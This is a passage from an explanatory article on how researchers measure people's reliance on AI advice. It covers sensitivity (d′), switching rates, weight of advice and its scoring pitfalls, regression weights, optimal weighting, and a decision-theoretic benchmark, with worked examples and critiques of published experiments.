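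The measure of judgement is called sensitivity, written *d′*. It is the distance between the average believability of right advice and that of wrong advice, in standard deviations:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of right advice that people follow, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that they follow. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.253 and 40% becomes −0.253. In the invented experiment, the sensitivity, *d′*, is therefore 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51. A *d′* of zero would mean that people could not tell right advice from wrong. Someone who followed 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice would have a *d′* of about 2.

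People who follow advice at very different rates can have nearly the same sensitivity. A cautious person who follows 40% of right advice and 22% of wrong advice scores about 0.52, and a trusting person who follows 80% and 63% scores about 0.51. The formula assumes that the believability of right and wrong advice follows bell curves of equal width, and it gives no usable answer if someone follows all or none of one kind of advice. That often happens when each participant sees only a few errors, so researchers may have to pool participants' data or use a statistical model.

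Berger and colleagues use the same two rates to predict final accuracy. If *p* is people's accuracy alone and *q* is the AI system's, then:

final accuracy = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*qH*

The three terms are the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person rightly keeps their answer, and where the person rightly accepts a correction. For the invented experiment, the formula gives 0.420 + 0.108 + 0.168, or 69.6%. This is slightly above the actual 69% because the formula assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently, but in this experiment they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

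The formula also shows when people would gain by following more advice. Berger and colleagues found that, on average, people followed right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. These rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.43, close to that in the invented experiment, but much less willingness to switch. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so people could have done much better by following more of the advice, even without getting better at judging it. When the AI system explained its advice in these tasks, Berger and colleagues found no consistent change in sensitivity or willingness to switch.

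### When less over-reliance is not an improvement

Suppose a designer adds a warning that AI systems make mistakes, and people in the invented experiment become more cautious:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
| Switched to wrong advice | 60 of 150 (40%) | 33 of 150 (22%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Final accuracy | 69.0% | 66.7% |

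The warning prevented 27 mistakes but stopped people correcting 50 others, so accuracy fell. Researchers who looked only at wrong advice would miss this loss and find only that the warning had nearly halved over-reliance. People had become no better at spotting errors. With a less accurate AI system, the same warning could have been useful, because more of the advice they rejected would have been wrong.

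Studies sometimes report only over-reliance or only under-reliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 studies measure over-reliance and only eight measure under-reliance, although some of the others may have reported RAIR instead.

Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested three interventions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They randomly assigned 400 people to four groups, each of which saw a different form of advice from GPT-4o. One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group read an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

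Everyone answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question had five options, and the software chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. The sensitivities here follow from the published rates:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
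| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting uncertain words had much the same effect as the invented warning. The share of wrong advice that people followed fell by 18 points, a statistically significant drop. The share of right advice they followed also fell, by 14 points. That drop was not significant, but this doesn't show that highlighting affected only responses to wrong advice. Bo and colleagues rightly describe the effect as a shift away from the model in general.

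The disclaimer did better because people followed more right advice and less wrong advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that it was the only intervention to improve appropriate reliance, which they measured by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). However, the ratio can rise just because people become more cautious. The invented warning raises it from 1.5 to 1.8 without making anyone better at judging advice.

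Caution alone cannot explain the disclaimer's result, because people followed right advice slightly more often with it. Chance might explain it, since Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, used only two LSAT questions, and found no such benefit when the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. The disclaimer was identical for right and wrong advice, so at best it helped people tell them apart by prompting them to check the reasoning for themselves.

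When a question has five options, the initial answer and the advice can be different and both wrong, which is impossible with two options. Bo and colleagues count someone who then keeps their own wrong answer as correctly relying on themselves, because switching would not have helped. Only 36% of initial answers were right, so many of the trials behind their RSR were probably of this kind. Schemmer and colleagues would not count these trials, so the RSR figures from the two experiments are not comparable.

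The interventions also made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 36% to 46% after the advice, but people could have reached 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the model's. Their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the model than when they made the right one.

More following can be mistaken for better judgement too. Mishra and colleagues, in the used-car experiment, call a decision appropriate reliance whenever the final answer is right. By that measure, reliance became more appropriate as people saw more about how the AI system had reached its advice:

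| What people saw | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments of the photographs and specifications | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People who saw the most information agreed with right advice nearly ten points more often than people who saw the least, but they also agreed with wrong advice about eight points more often. Their accuracy improved because they agreed with more of the advice overall, and 75% of it was right. Everyone would have been even more accurate if they had accepted all of it without looking at the cars. Mishra and colleagues recognise this, and conclude that the extra information made the advice more persuasive without making its errors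 easier to detect.

When the separate assessments pointed the same way, showing them raised agreement with right advice from 71% to 80% and agreement with wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. When the assessments conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues also tested directly whether the separate assessments or the explanations changed agreement more for right advice than for wrong advice, and found no sign that either did. But each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in judgement.

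Because participants in this experiment gave no initial answers, nobody can calculate their RAIR or RSR. The agreement rates include people who would have given the same answer without advice, so sensitivity calculated from these rates reflects knowledge of cars as well as judgement of advice. Suppose someone ignores the advice and gets 60% of two-option questions right, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their answers will match 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity of 0.51. The comparison between displays is still sound, because random assignment made the groups equally knowledgeable on average.

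### When RAIR and RSR are not comparable

Even when an experiment records people's initial answers, RAIR and RSR are calculated from different trials. RAIR covers only trials on which people started out wrong, so it mostly reflects less knowledgeable people and harder questions, while RSR covers only trials on which they started out right, so it mostly reflects more knowledgeable people and easier questions. Equal scores, such as the 0.60 for both in the invented experiment, therefore don't show that the same person is equally good at accepting corrections and resisting errors.

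Pooling trials from different people can even create the appearance of judgement where there is none. Suppose half the participants are right 80% of the time and never switch, while the other half are right 40% of the time and always switch when the advice contradicts them. Nobody pays any attention to whether the advice is right. If each half sees 100 pieces of right advice and 100 pieces of wrong advice, the results are:

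| | People who never switch | People who always switch | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0 of 20 (0%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| RSR | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |

The pooled figures imply a sensitivity of about 1.1, twice that in the main example. Calculating each person's RAIR and RSR before averaging removes the illusion, because both averages are then 50%. But this requires enough trials from each person. Schemmer and colleagues showed each participant eight pieces of right advice, and people were initially wrong a little less than half the time, so each person's RAIR was based on about four trials. Someone who was initially right on all eight would have no RAIR. Bo and colleagues asked only two LSAT questions and had to pool people's answers. The sensitivities calculated from their results may therefore be too high, although random assignment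 should have given all four groups a similar mix of people.

Differences between questions can distort comparisons between groups in the same way. Suppose experts and novices respond identically to right advice that contradicts them. Both switch 80% of the time on easy questions, where they have usually just made a slip, and 40% of the time on hard ones, where they may have a firm misconception. Each group answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions with right advice:

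| | Switches on easy questions | Switches on hard questions | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32 of 40 (80%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| Experts | 4 of 5 (80%) | 14 of 35 (40%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The experts seem more stubborn only because nearly all their mistakes were on hard questions. The same problem affects comparisons between countries, age groups, and studies that used different questions.

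Random assignment solves this problem as long as the groups' initial answers remain comparable. In the hotel-review experiment, initial accuracy was 55.5% without the highlighted words and 53.9% with them, which is close enough for a fair comparison. But the treatment can also change initial answers. Training or a bonus for accuracy may make people more careful from the start, and Noti and Chen found that advice on earlier cases changed people's initial answers to later ones. An arm with better initial answers will have fewer and harder mistakes left to correct, so its RAIR may fall even though people respond to advice exactly as before.

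To prevent this, researchers can collect all the initial answers before assigning people to arms. If the groups already differ, researchers can calculate the switching rate for each question and give every question the same weight in both groups. In the example of experts and novices, weighting easy and hard questions equally gives both groups an RAIR of 60%. This works only if each group has made enough mistakes on every question, and the experts made only five on the easy questions. In a randomised experiment, researchers can also compare final accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. That comparison uses every trial, so it stays fair even if the treatment changed people's initial answers.

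## Scoring numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, a person can go part of the way towards the advice, which nobody can do between Rome and New York. Researchers usually score that movement as the weight of advice, or WOA:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), a person guesses that Paris and Amsterdam are 400 km apart by air, reads that an adviser said 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The person has moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, so the WOA is 0.5. Staying at 400 km would give 0, and adopting 500 km would give 1. Because the score is a proportion, researchers can average it over questions about kilometres, calories and prices.

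### Where the formula fails

The formula works well when the advice is some distance from the initial answer and the final answer lies between the two. Other cases cause trouble:

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | WOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 500 | 450 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 500 | 540 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 500 | 380 | −0.2 |
| 400 | 402 | 410 | 5 |
| 400 | 402 | 390 | −5 |
| 400 | 400 | 450 | Undefined (50 divided by 0) |

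A score is above 1 when a person overshoots the advice and negative when they move away from it. Advice close to the person's first estimate distorts the average most. If the advice is only 2 km away, a change of 10 km that may mean nothing gives a score of 5 or −5. If 49 trials each have a WOA of 0.4, one more trial with a WOA of 5 raises the average to 0.49.

How often scores are undefined or fall outside the range 0 to 1 depends on the task. For *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) asked 50 people to estimate the number of coins in six photographs. Of the 300 scores, two (0.67%) were undefined and eight (2.67%) fell below 0 or above 1. They treated the two undefined scores as missing and truncated the other eight, changing each to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer. The average score was 0.24. Even if all eight scores had been −1, truncation would have raised the average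 by less than 0.03. In their next two studies, people practised first and learned the right answers, and 3.5% and 4.6% of the scores were undefined, presumably because practice brought more estimates into line with the advice.

Leaving out undefined scores removes the trials on which the person and the adviser agreed exactly. If the advice is good, people who know the subject lose the most trials. An average over the remaining trials then gives more weight to people who know less, who may have more reason to take advice.

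Scores outside the range are a harder choice, since truncating them and deleting them both shift the average. Suppose everyone starts at 400 and is advised 500. One group ignores the advice but wavers when asked again, so half of them finish at 380 and half at 420. Another group means to adopt the advice but is equally imprecise, finishing at 480 or 520:

| | All scores kept | Truncated | Deleted if outside 0 to 1 |
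|---|---|---|---|
| People who ignore the advice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| People who adopt the advice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Both remedies pull the averages towards the middle, so a real difference between two arms looks smaller than it is. The distortion grows as the advice gets closer to the person's first estimate. If the advice is 410 instead of 500, the people who ignore it score −2 and 2. Truncation turns these scores into 0 and 1, which average 0.5, as if the group had moved halfway to the advice.

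Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, acknowledge that changing negative scores to zero biases results towards finding that people took advice. They consider the problem small because most final answers lie between the initial answer and the advice. Researchers could measure the bias in a given experiment by including a no-advice arm and scoring it by the same rules.

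Häusser and colleagues used a version of the formula that ignores the direction of movement. Someone who goes from 400 to 350 after being advised 500 therefore scores 0.5, the same as someone who goes to 450. They also reduced to 1 any score above 1, which affected 236 of their 2,880 scores (8%). In their experiment, the average WOA was 0.43 for the 46 students who had stayed awake all night and 0.34 for the 50 who had slept. The researchers interpret this as greater use of advice by the tired students.

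But tired people may just give more erratic answers, which raise the score when it ignores the direction of each change. The difference was clearest with a mediocre adviser, whose estimates were wrong by 55% on average. With the better adviser, it was small enough to be due to chance. Recalculating the scores with their signs would show whether the tired students moved further towards the advice.

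Researchers can also exclude problem trials by a fixed rule. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had people judge the direction of moving dots, with advice from artificial advisers. They excluded trials where the person's first answer and the advice were less than 5 degrees apart. If the final answer fell outside the range between the two, they scored it as 0 or 1 when it was up to 10 degrees outside and discarded it when it was further out. This removes most of the extreme scores, but it also removes answers in which people reacted strongly against the advice.

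### Different strategies with the same average

An average WOA of 0.4 does not mean that anyone moved 40% of the way. These three groups all have that average:

| | Ignore the advice | Adopt it | Compromise | Average WOA of those who compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Nobody compromises | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| A mixture | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.5 |

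The difference matters when the advice is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 400, everyone starts there, and the advice is 500. If everyone moves 40% of the way towards the advice, they all finish at 440. If 40% of people adopt the advice outright and the rest ignore it, 60% are exactly right and 40% are wrong by 100. The average error is 40 either way, but if an error of more than 50 is dangerous, as it might be with a drug dose, only the second group makes dangerous errors. The remedies also differ, because a warning that makes fewer people adopt advice outright would not help a group that always compromises.

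In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick plotted individual scores and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1 that an average would hide. People often chose either their own answer or the advice, and at other times settled halfway between the two.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion about advice from a machine. Its 89 participants judged the proportions of blue and orange pixels in a display, marked their answer on a slider, saw a recommendation and marked a second answer. They did this about a hundred times and saw the correct answer after each trial. The truncated scores had peaks at 0 and 1, like Soll and Larrick's, but the raw scores did not. Truncation had created the peaks by moving the 26% of scores that were below 0 or above 1 to those limits.

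Love and colleagues suggest that many scores fell outside the range because people used the mouse imprecisely. The recommendations were usually close to people's own answers, so a small slip could turn an intended 1 into 1.3. Scores above 1 were indeed about half as common when the recommendations were further from those answers (6.9% against 14.3%). This does not explain Soll and Larrick's peaks at 0 and 1, which together held about 20% of the answers, because too few of their scores (4.6%) fell outside the range.

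For each participant, Love and colleagues then plotted how far the person's estimate moved against how far away the advice was. If someone always moves the same share of the way, the points lie along a straight line. The line bends upwards if they move a larger share of the way towards distant advice, perhaps because it makes them doubt themselves, and flattens if distant advice makes them doubt the machine. A straight line fitted best for 63 of the 89 participants early in the experiment and for 50 late in the experiment.

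The paper's title overstates what these results show. A straight line was the best fit both times for only 36 people. A straight line also describes someone who always ignores advice (a slope of 0) or always adopts it (a slope of 1), and the researchers did not fit a model of people who switch between the two. If someone fully adopted the advice 40% of the time and ignored it otherwise, their points would form two rows, but the best single line through them would still have a slope of about 0.4. Love and colleagues saw little sign of such rows in their plots, which is reasonable evidence against switching, though weaker than a formal comparison of models. Their task was also unusually uniform, and people who make the same kind of judgement a hundred times, with feedback, may settle into a routine they would not use for unrelated questions.

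*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) presents a model that treats each answer as the result of two steps. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and the model estimates the probability of each choice. If the person compromises, the model also estimates how far they move toward the advice. Researchers can then test whether a change to the experiment affects the choice, the size of the compromise or both.

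They applied the model to data from a 2019 paper by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, which had found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. According to the model, the preference came from the first step, where people were more likely to adopt the advice outright if it came from an algorithm. Those who compromised moved no further towards an algorithm's advice than towards a person's.

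The model only accepts scores from 0 to 1, so researchers must first truncate or delete any outside that range. This is usually harmless when participants type their numbers, but when they use a slider, truncation could create thousands of apparent decisions to decline or adopt the advice, as the data from Love and colleagues show.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common strategy overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But both studies and individuals varied widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Inferring a strategy from the average is therefore unsafe, and a histogram of the scores is easy to publish alongside it.

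### How far people usually move

Bailey and colleagues combined 346 average scores from 129 sets of data, with 17,296 participants in all. The overall average was 0.39. Of the features they examined, what participants had read about the adviser mattered most:

| Description of the adviser | Average movement towards the advice | After correction for possible missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests low quality, such as a novice | 32% | 29% |
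| Neutral, such as another participant | 37% | 36% |
| Suggests high quality, such as an expert | 48% | 41% |

The correction adjusts for publication bias, the tendency of studies with striking results to be published more often than others. It is a rough guess at what the missing studies would have found. Statistical tests found signs of bias across all the studies together but not within any of the three groups. If the correction is about right, an expert label adds 12 percentage points compared with a novice label, instead of 16.

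The difference between low and neutral quality was statistically significant (p = 0.037) in Bailey and colleagues' main analysis, which allowed for other features of the studies. Yet they write in their discussion that the two did not differ, and attribute this to people's fear of bad advice. They also conclude that perceived quality predicted the use of advice while actual accuracy did not, but they had left accuracy out of that analysis because they could determine it for only 35% of the scores.

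Single experiments have found larger gaps. Wang and Du's participants had an average WOA of 0.51 with an adviser described as trained and 0.20 with one described as untrained. Häusser and colleagues found averages of 0.50 for an adviser supposedly ranked 7th out of 100 and 0.28 for one supposedly ranked 52nd. In both experiments, the adviser presented as better also gave better advice, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

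The type of question also mattered, at least when the adviser was described neutrally. People moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as stock forecasts. Age, sex and national culture made no detectable difference, though hardly any of the studies included children or people over 65.

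Bailey and colleagues finished searching for studies in early 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so their figures are mainly useful for comparison. If calling an adviser an expert can raise the WOA by about 10 points, a difference of that size between advice labelled "AI" and advice labelled "human" may reflect only what participants assume about the quality of each. This was apparently the case when Vodrahalli and colleagues varied the label.

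### Replacing the ratio with a regression

Most of the formula's defects come from dividing by the distance to the advice on every trial. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, avoid this by estimating the weight from all the trials at once. Rebholz (2023) gives the equations on a poster about the method. In their simplest form, they are:

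Fᵢⱼ = ωᵢⱼAᵢⱼ + (1 − ωᵢⱼ)Iᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

ωᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ

*F* is the final answer that person *i* gives to item *j*, *A* is the advice and *I* is the initial answer. ω is the weight of the advice, and ε is the part of the final answer that the advice and initial answer don't explain. The second equation builds the weight from an average (β₀), an adjustment for the person (*u*) and an adjustment for the item (*v*), as in the mixed-effects models for right-or-wrong answers. Researchers can add further terms, such as one for whether the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

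Three trials are enough to show the advantage:

| Distance from initial answer to advice | Distance moved | WOA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.4 |

The average WOA is 1.93, or 0.6 after truncation. A regression finds the one weight that best predicts the distances moved. Ignoring the adjustments for people and items, this is the sum of the two distances multiplied together, divided by the sum of the squared distances to the advice:

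(2 × 10 + 100 × 40 + 200 × 80) / (2² + 100² + 200²) = 20,020 / 50,004 = 0.40

The first trial rightly has almost no effect, because advice only 2 away from the initial answer reveals almost nothing about how much weight a person gives to advice. Researchers can keep trials on which the advice equalled the initial answer and don't have to truncate anything. Love and colleagues recommend the slope of their straight lines for the same reasons.

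The regression also has weaknesses. Advice that is far from a person's first estimate has the most influence on the result, so if some answers are in the hundreds and others in the tens of thousands, the large ones largely determine the weight unless the researcher rescales them. The two weights must also add up to 1. Someone who starts at 400, reads 500 and decides that both are too low might finish at 600, and the model can only treat the excess as error. A weight of 0.4 can still be an average across people who adopt the advice and people who ignore it. The experiment also still needs a no-advice arm.

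It also assumes that the weight is the same however far the advice is from the initial estimate, unless the researcher adds that distance to the second equation. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found that the weight changes with distance. Participants estimated how far apart European capitals are, and software generated advice between 5% and 75% above or below each initial answer. They gave little weight to very close advice, more to moderately distant advice, and gradually less as the advice got further away. Two experiments could therefore report different weights only because the advice in one was closer to participants' initial estimates.

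According to Kämmer (2023), Reeshad Dalal and a colleague named Baines argue that researchers rely too much on WOA and similar formulas and should turn to polynomial regression. This adds squares and products of the initial answer and the advice, so that the relationship can curve. However, no single number then describes how much weight people gave to the advice.

The choice of method can affect what a study seems to show about AI advice. Rebholz reanalysed data from Logg and colleagues and found that laypeople gave more weight to algorithmic than to human advice, while experts treated the two alike. Himmelstein and Budescu found that both groups were more likely to adopt algorithmic advice outright than human advice. The findings may be compatible, since experts gave little weight to any advice and a few extra adoptions might hardly change their average.

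### How far people should have moved

WOA measures the advice's influence, and whether that influence helped or hurt depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. The actual flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam is 429 km. Moving from 400 to 450 km reduced the person's error from 29 km to 21 km, while fully adopting the advice would have raised it to 71 km. A WOA of 0.29 would have given the correct distance.

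Nobody can know the best weight for a single trial in advance, but researchers can work out the best average weight over many. If neither the person nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, it is:

best weight = *P*² / (*P*² + *Q*²)

*P* and *Q* are the typical sizes of the person's and the adviser's errors, measured as standard deviations. If they are equal, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the person is typically wrong by 30 and the adviser by 10, the best weight is 900 / (900 + 100), or 0.9. If those errors are swapped, it is 0.1. Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.39, which would be far too low in the first of these unequal cases and far too high in the second. They treat 0.5 as the rational weight, which is fair when the adviser is much like the participant but wrong when the adviser is an expert or a good AI system.

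Love and colleagues made their machine accurate, then inaccurate, then accurate again. The best weights here are approximate and follow from the errors they report, in percentage points:

| Recommendations | People's average error before advice | Average error of the advice | Average WOA | Best weight | People's average error after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Over 0.9 | 1.58 |
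| Inaccurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | Under 0.3 | 2.75 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | Over 0.9 | 1.79 |

People moved furthest towards the machine's advice when the WOA was 0.57, but that was still not nearly far enough, and they could have halved their remaining error by copying the machine. They were close to the best weight when they moved least. A researcher who saw only the WOAs might therefore mistake the 0.57 for over-reliance. Participants had seen the right answer after every trial, so they had a fair chance to learn how good the machine was.

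The comparison with 0.5 is easier to defend in Zonca and colleagues' study of moving dots. They designed the seven artificial advisers to be, on average, about as accurate as each participant, and in the first experiment participants and advisers were both right a little under half the time. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.36, which was too little on the whole. But 0.5 is the right weight only on average, because some advisers were more accurate than the participant and others less.

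### Shifts in confidence

Advice can affect people without changing their answer. In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, 27 students gave estimates before and after advice, and each time rated their confidence from 1 to 7. When the advice was closest to their own answer, students kept that answer about 80% of the time, which gives a WOA of zero. Their confidence also rose most when the advice was this close. It did not rise when the advice was more than about 35–40% away from their answer. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in various foods, produced a similar pattern.

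If the researchers had measured only WOA, they would have concluded that people mostly ignored close advice, but the students apparently took it as confirmation of their own estimates. The software had calculated the "adviser's" estimate from the student's own, so the agreement was not evidence that the student was right, though the students could not have known this.

Asking for a range as well as a best guess can also show whether advice made someone more certain without changing their estimate. For example, someone might estimate 400 and be almost certain that the answer is between 300 and 500. After reading advice of 410, they might still estimate 400 but narrow their range to between 360 and 440, which is less than half as wide.

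Measuring confidence also makes right-or-wrong questions more informative, provided that researchers score confidence in the advised answer rather than in whichever answer the person gave. Suppose someone is 70% sure that New York is further north than Rome, and so 30% sure of Rome. If advice favouring Rome leaves them only 55% sure of New York, they have not switched answers, but their confidence in Rome has risen by 15 points. If they instead switch and are 70% sure of Rome, it has risen by 40 points, but subtracting one stated confidence from the other would show no change because both are 70%.

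A student who starts at 7 out of 7 on these ratings cannot report higher confidence, so the average gain will look smaller on easy questions. One person's step from 4 to 5 may also reflect a larger change in confidence than another's. Percentages are easier to interpret because researchers can check them against accuracy. If advice raises people's average confidence from 60% to 80% while the share of right answers stays at 60%, it has made them overconfident, even if nobody changed an answer. As with answers, measuring the effect of advice on confidence requires a no-advice arm.

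## Comparing behaviour with a rational decision-maker

In the invented experiment with 1,000 two-option trials, people gave the AI system's answer on 210 of the 300 trials where it was wrong, and rejected it on only 100 of the 700 trials where it was right. By the common definition, their main fault is over-reliance. But accepting all the advice would have raised their accuracy from 69% to 70%.

In *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, an earlier version of *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this contradiction comes from the definition itself, and point out that it also appears in real studies. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition to the same data, they find that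 most of the lost accuracy comes from people accepting wrong advice.

The usual definition also judges people by outcomes they could not have known, as in the example of the umbrella on a dry day. If an AI system is right 80% of the time when a person is unsure, following it in those cases is the best choice, but the researcher will record over-reliance one time in five. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld call this "outcome-graded" judgement. They prefer "strategy-graded" judgement, which depends on whether the person or the AI system could be expected to do better. Guo and colleagues turn strategy-graded judgement into a calculation.

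### Calculating the benchmark

The calculation compares participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees a participant's initial answer, the advice and any other information the researchers choose to include. This decision-maker knows how often each answer is right in cases of that kind and picks the answer with the higher expected score.

Suppose that people in the invented experiment also rated their confidence in each initial answer. The 400 disagreement trials then divide as follows:

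| Confidence in the initial answer | Trials | Person right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Low | 250 | 50 | 200 |

The rational decision-maker keeps the initial answer when confidence is high and takes the advice when it is low. That gives 100 + 200 = 300 right answers on the disagreement trials. On the other 600 trials, where the person and the AI system agreed, 450 answers were right whatever anyone chose. These are the quantities that Guo and colleagues define, with their values here:

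| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreement trials on which people give the AI system's answer | 210 of 400 (52.5%) |
| Rational reliance level | The same share for the rational decision-maker | 250 of 400 (62.5%) |
| Rational baseline | Best score from always following the person or always following the AI system | 0.70 |
| Rational benchmark | Best score from choosing between them case by case | 0.75 |
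| Available gain | Benchmark minus baseline | 0.05 |
| Behavioural performance | What people actually scored | 0.69 |

The reliance level equals the switch fraction when researchers divide by disagreement trials. Guo and colleagues say that people over-rely if their level is above the rational one and under-rely if it is below. The people in the invented experiment under-rely, since their level is 52.5% and the rational level is 62.5%, although they over-rely by the common definition.

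People scored six points below the benchmark. They may have followed the advice too seldom, or followed it on the wrong trials. To separate these explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score that the rational decision-maker could get while following the advice exactly as often as people did. With only 210 switches, the rational decision-maker does best by making them all on low-confidence trials. The AI system is right on 80% of those, which gives 168 right answers. Keeping the initial answer on the other 40 low-confidence trials gives eight more, and keeping it on the high-confidence trials gives 100. Adding the 450 from the trials with no disagreement brings the total to 726 right answers, a score of 0.726.

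Reliance loss is the part of the shortfall that comes from following too much or too little advice. Discrimination loss is the part that comes from following it on the wrong trials. Both are fractions of the available gain:

reliance loss = (0.75 − 0.726) / 0.05 = 0.48

discrimination loss = (0.726 − 0.69) / 0.05 = 0.72

People gave 60 fewer right answers than the rational decision-maker, 24 because they switched too rarely and 36 because they switched on the wrong occasions. The total loss was 1.2 times the available gain because people ended up below the baseline.

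Guo and colleagues measure these losses in points scored because relying on advice too much or too little does not always lower the score. If the person and the AI system were each right half the time on every kind of trial where they disagreed, someone who always followed the advice would score as well as someone who never did. Comparing only their reliance levels could make one of them look badly mistaken.

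If reliance loss is large, it may help to tell people how accurate the AI system is overall, whereas if discrimination loss is large, they need to know where the system is likely to fail. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other. Discrimination loss can arise because a person misjudges either the AI system's chance of being right or their own.

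It would be a mistake to read discrimination loss as a direct measure of skill, because it also depends on how often people follow the advice. The invented warning that made people more cautious shows this, as do two simple strategies applied to the same trials:

| | Reliance level | Final accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without the warning | 52.5% | 69.0% | 0.48 | 0.72 |
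| People with the warning | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.40 | 0.26 |
| Accepting all the advice | 100% | 70.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Following at random, at the rational level | 62.5% | 66.3% | 0 | 1.75 |

The rise in reliance loss correctly shows that the warning made people follow too little advice. But discrimination loss fell by almost two thirds, even though people's sensitivity (*d′*) hardly changed. Someone who accepts all the advice has no discrimination loss, even if they never read the questions. Researchers who compare groups with very different reliance levels should therefore report sensitivity too.

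### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments. They plotted the results without giving numerical estimates, so the descriptions below cover only directions and rough sizes.

Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's 2019 experiment asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan concluded that people did better and accepted more advice when the display contained more information from the AI system. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis shows that the AI system alone beat people in every one of these conditions. Even the benchmark, a rational decision-maker choosing between the person's answers and the AI system's, scored barely higher than the AI system alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either does alone.

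In the same data, telling people how accurate the system was led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, but similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people see where the system was better than them. It isn't obvious how it could, since the figure was the same for every review. Perhaps it encouraged people to defer to the system on the reviews they were least sure about.

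Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of a dominant AI system by choosing one about as accurate as their participants. On LSAT questions, people with its advice did better than either people or the system alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues confirm that people followed the advice more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but find that this reduced their performance very little. People achieved only a small part of the available gain, and most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. If that is right, a general warning to trust the system less would have helped little, and explanations would have needed to show people which answers were doubtful.

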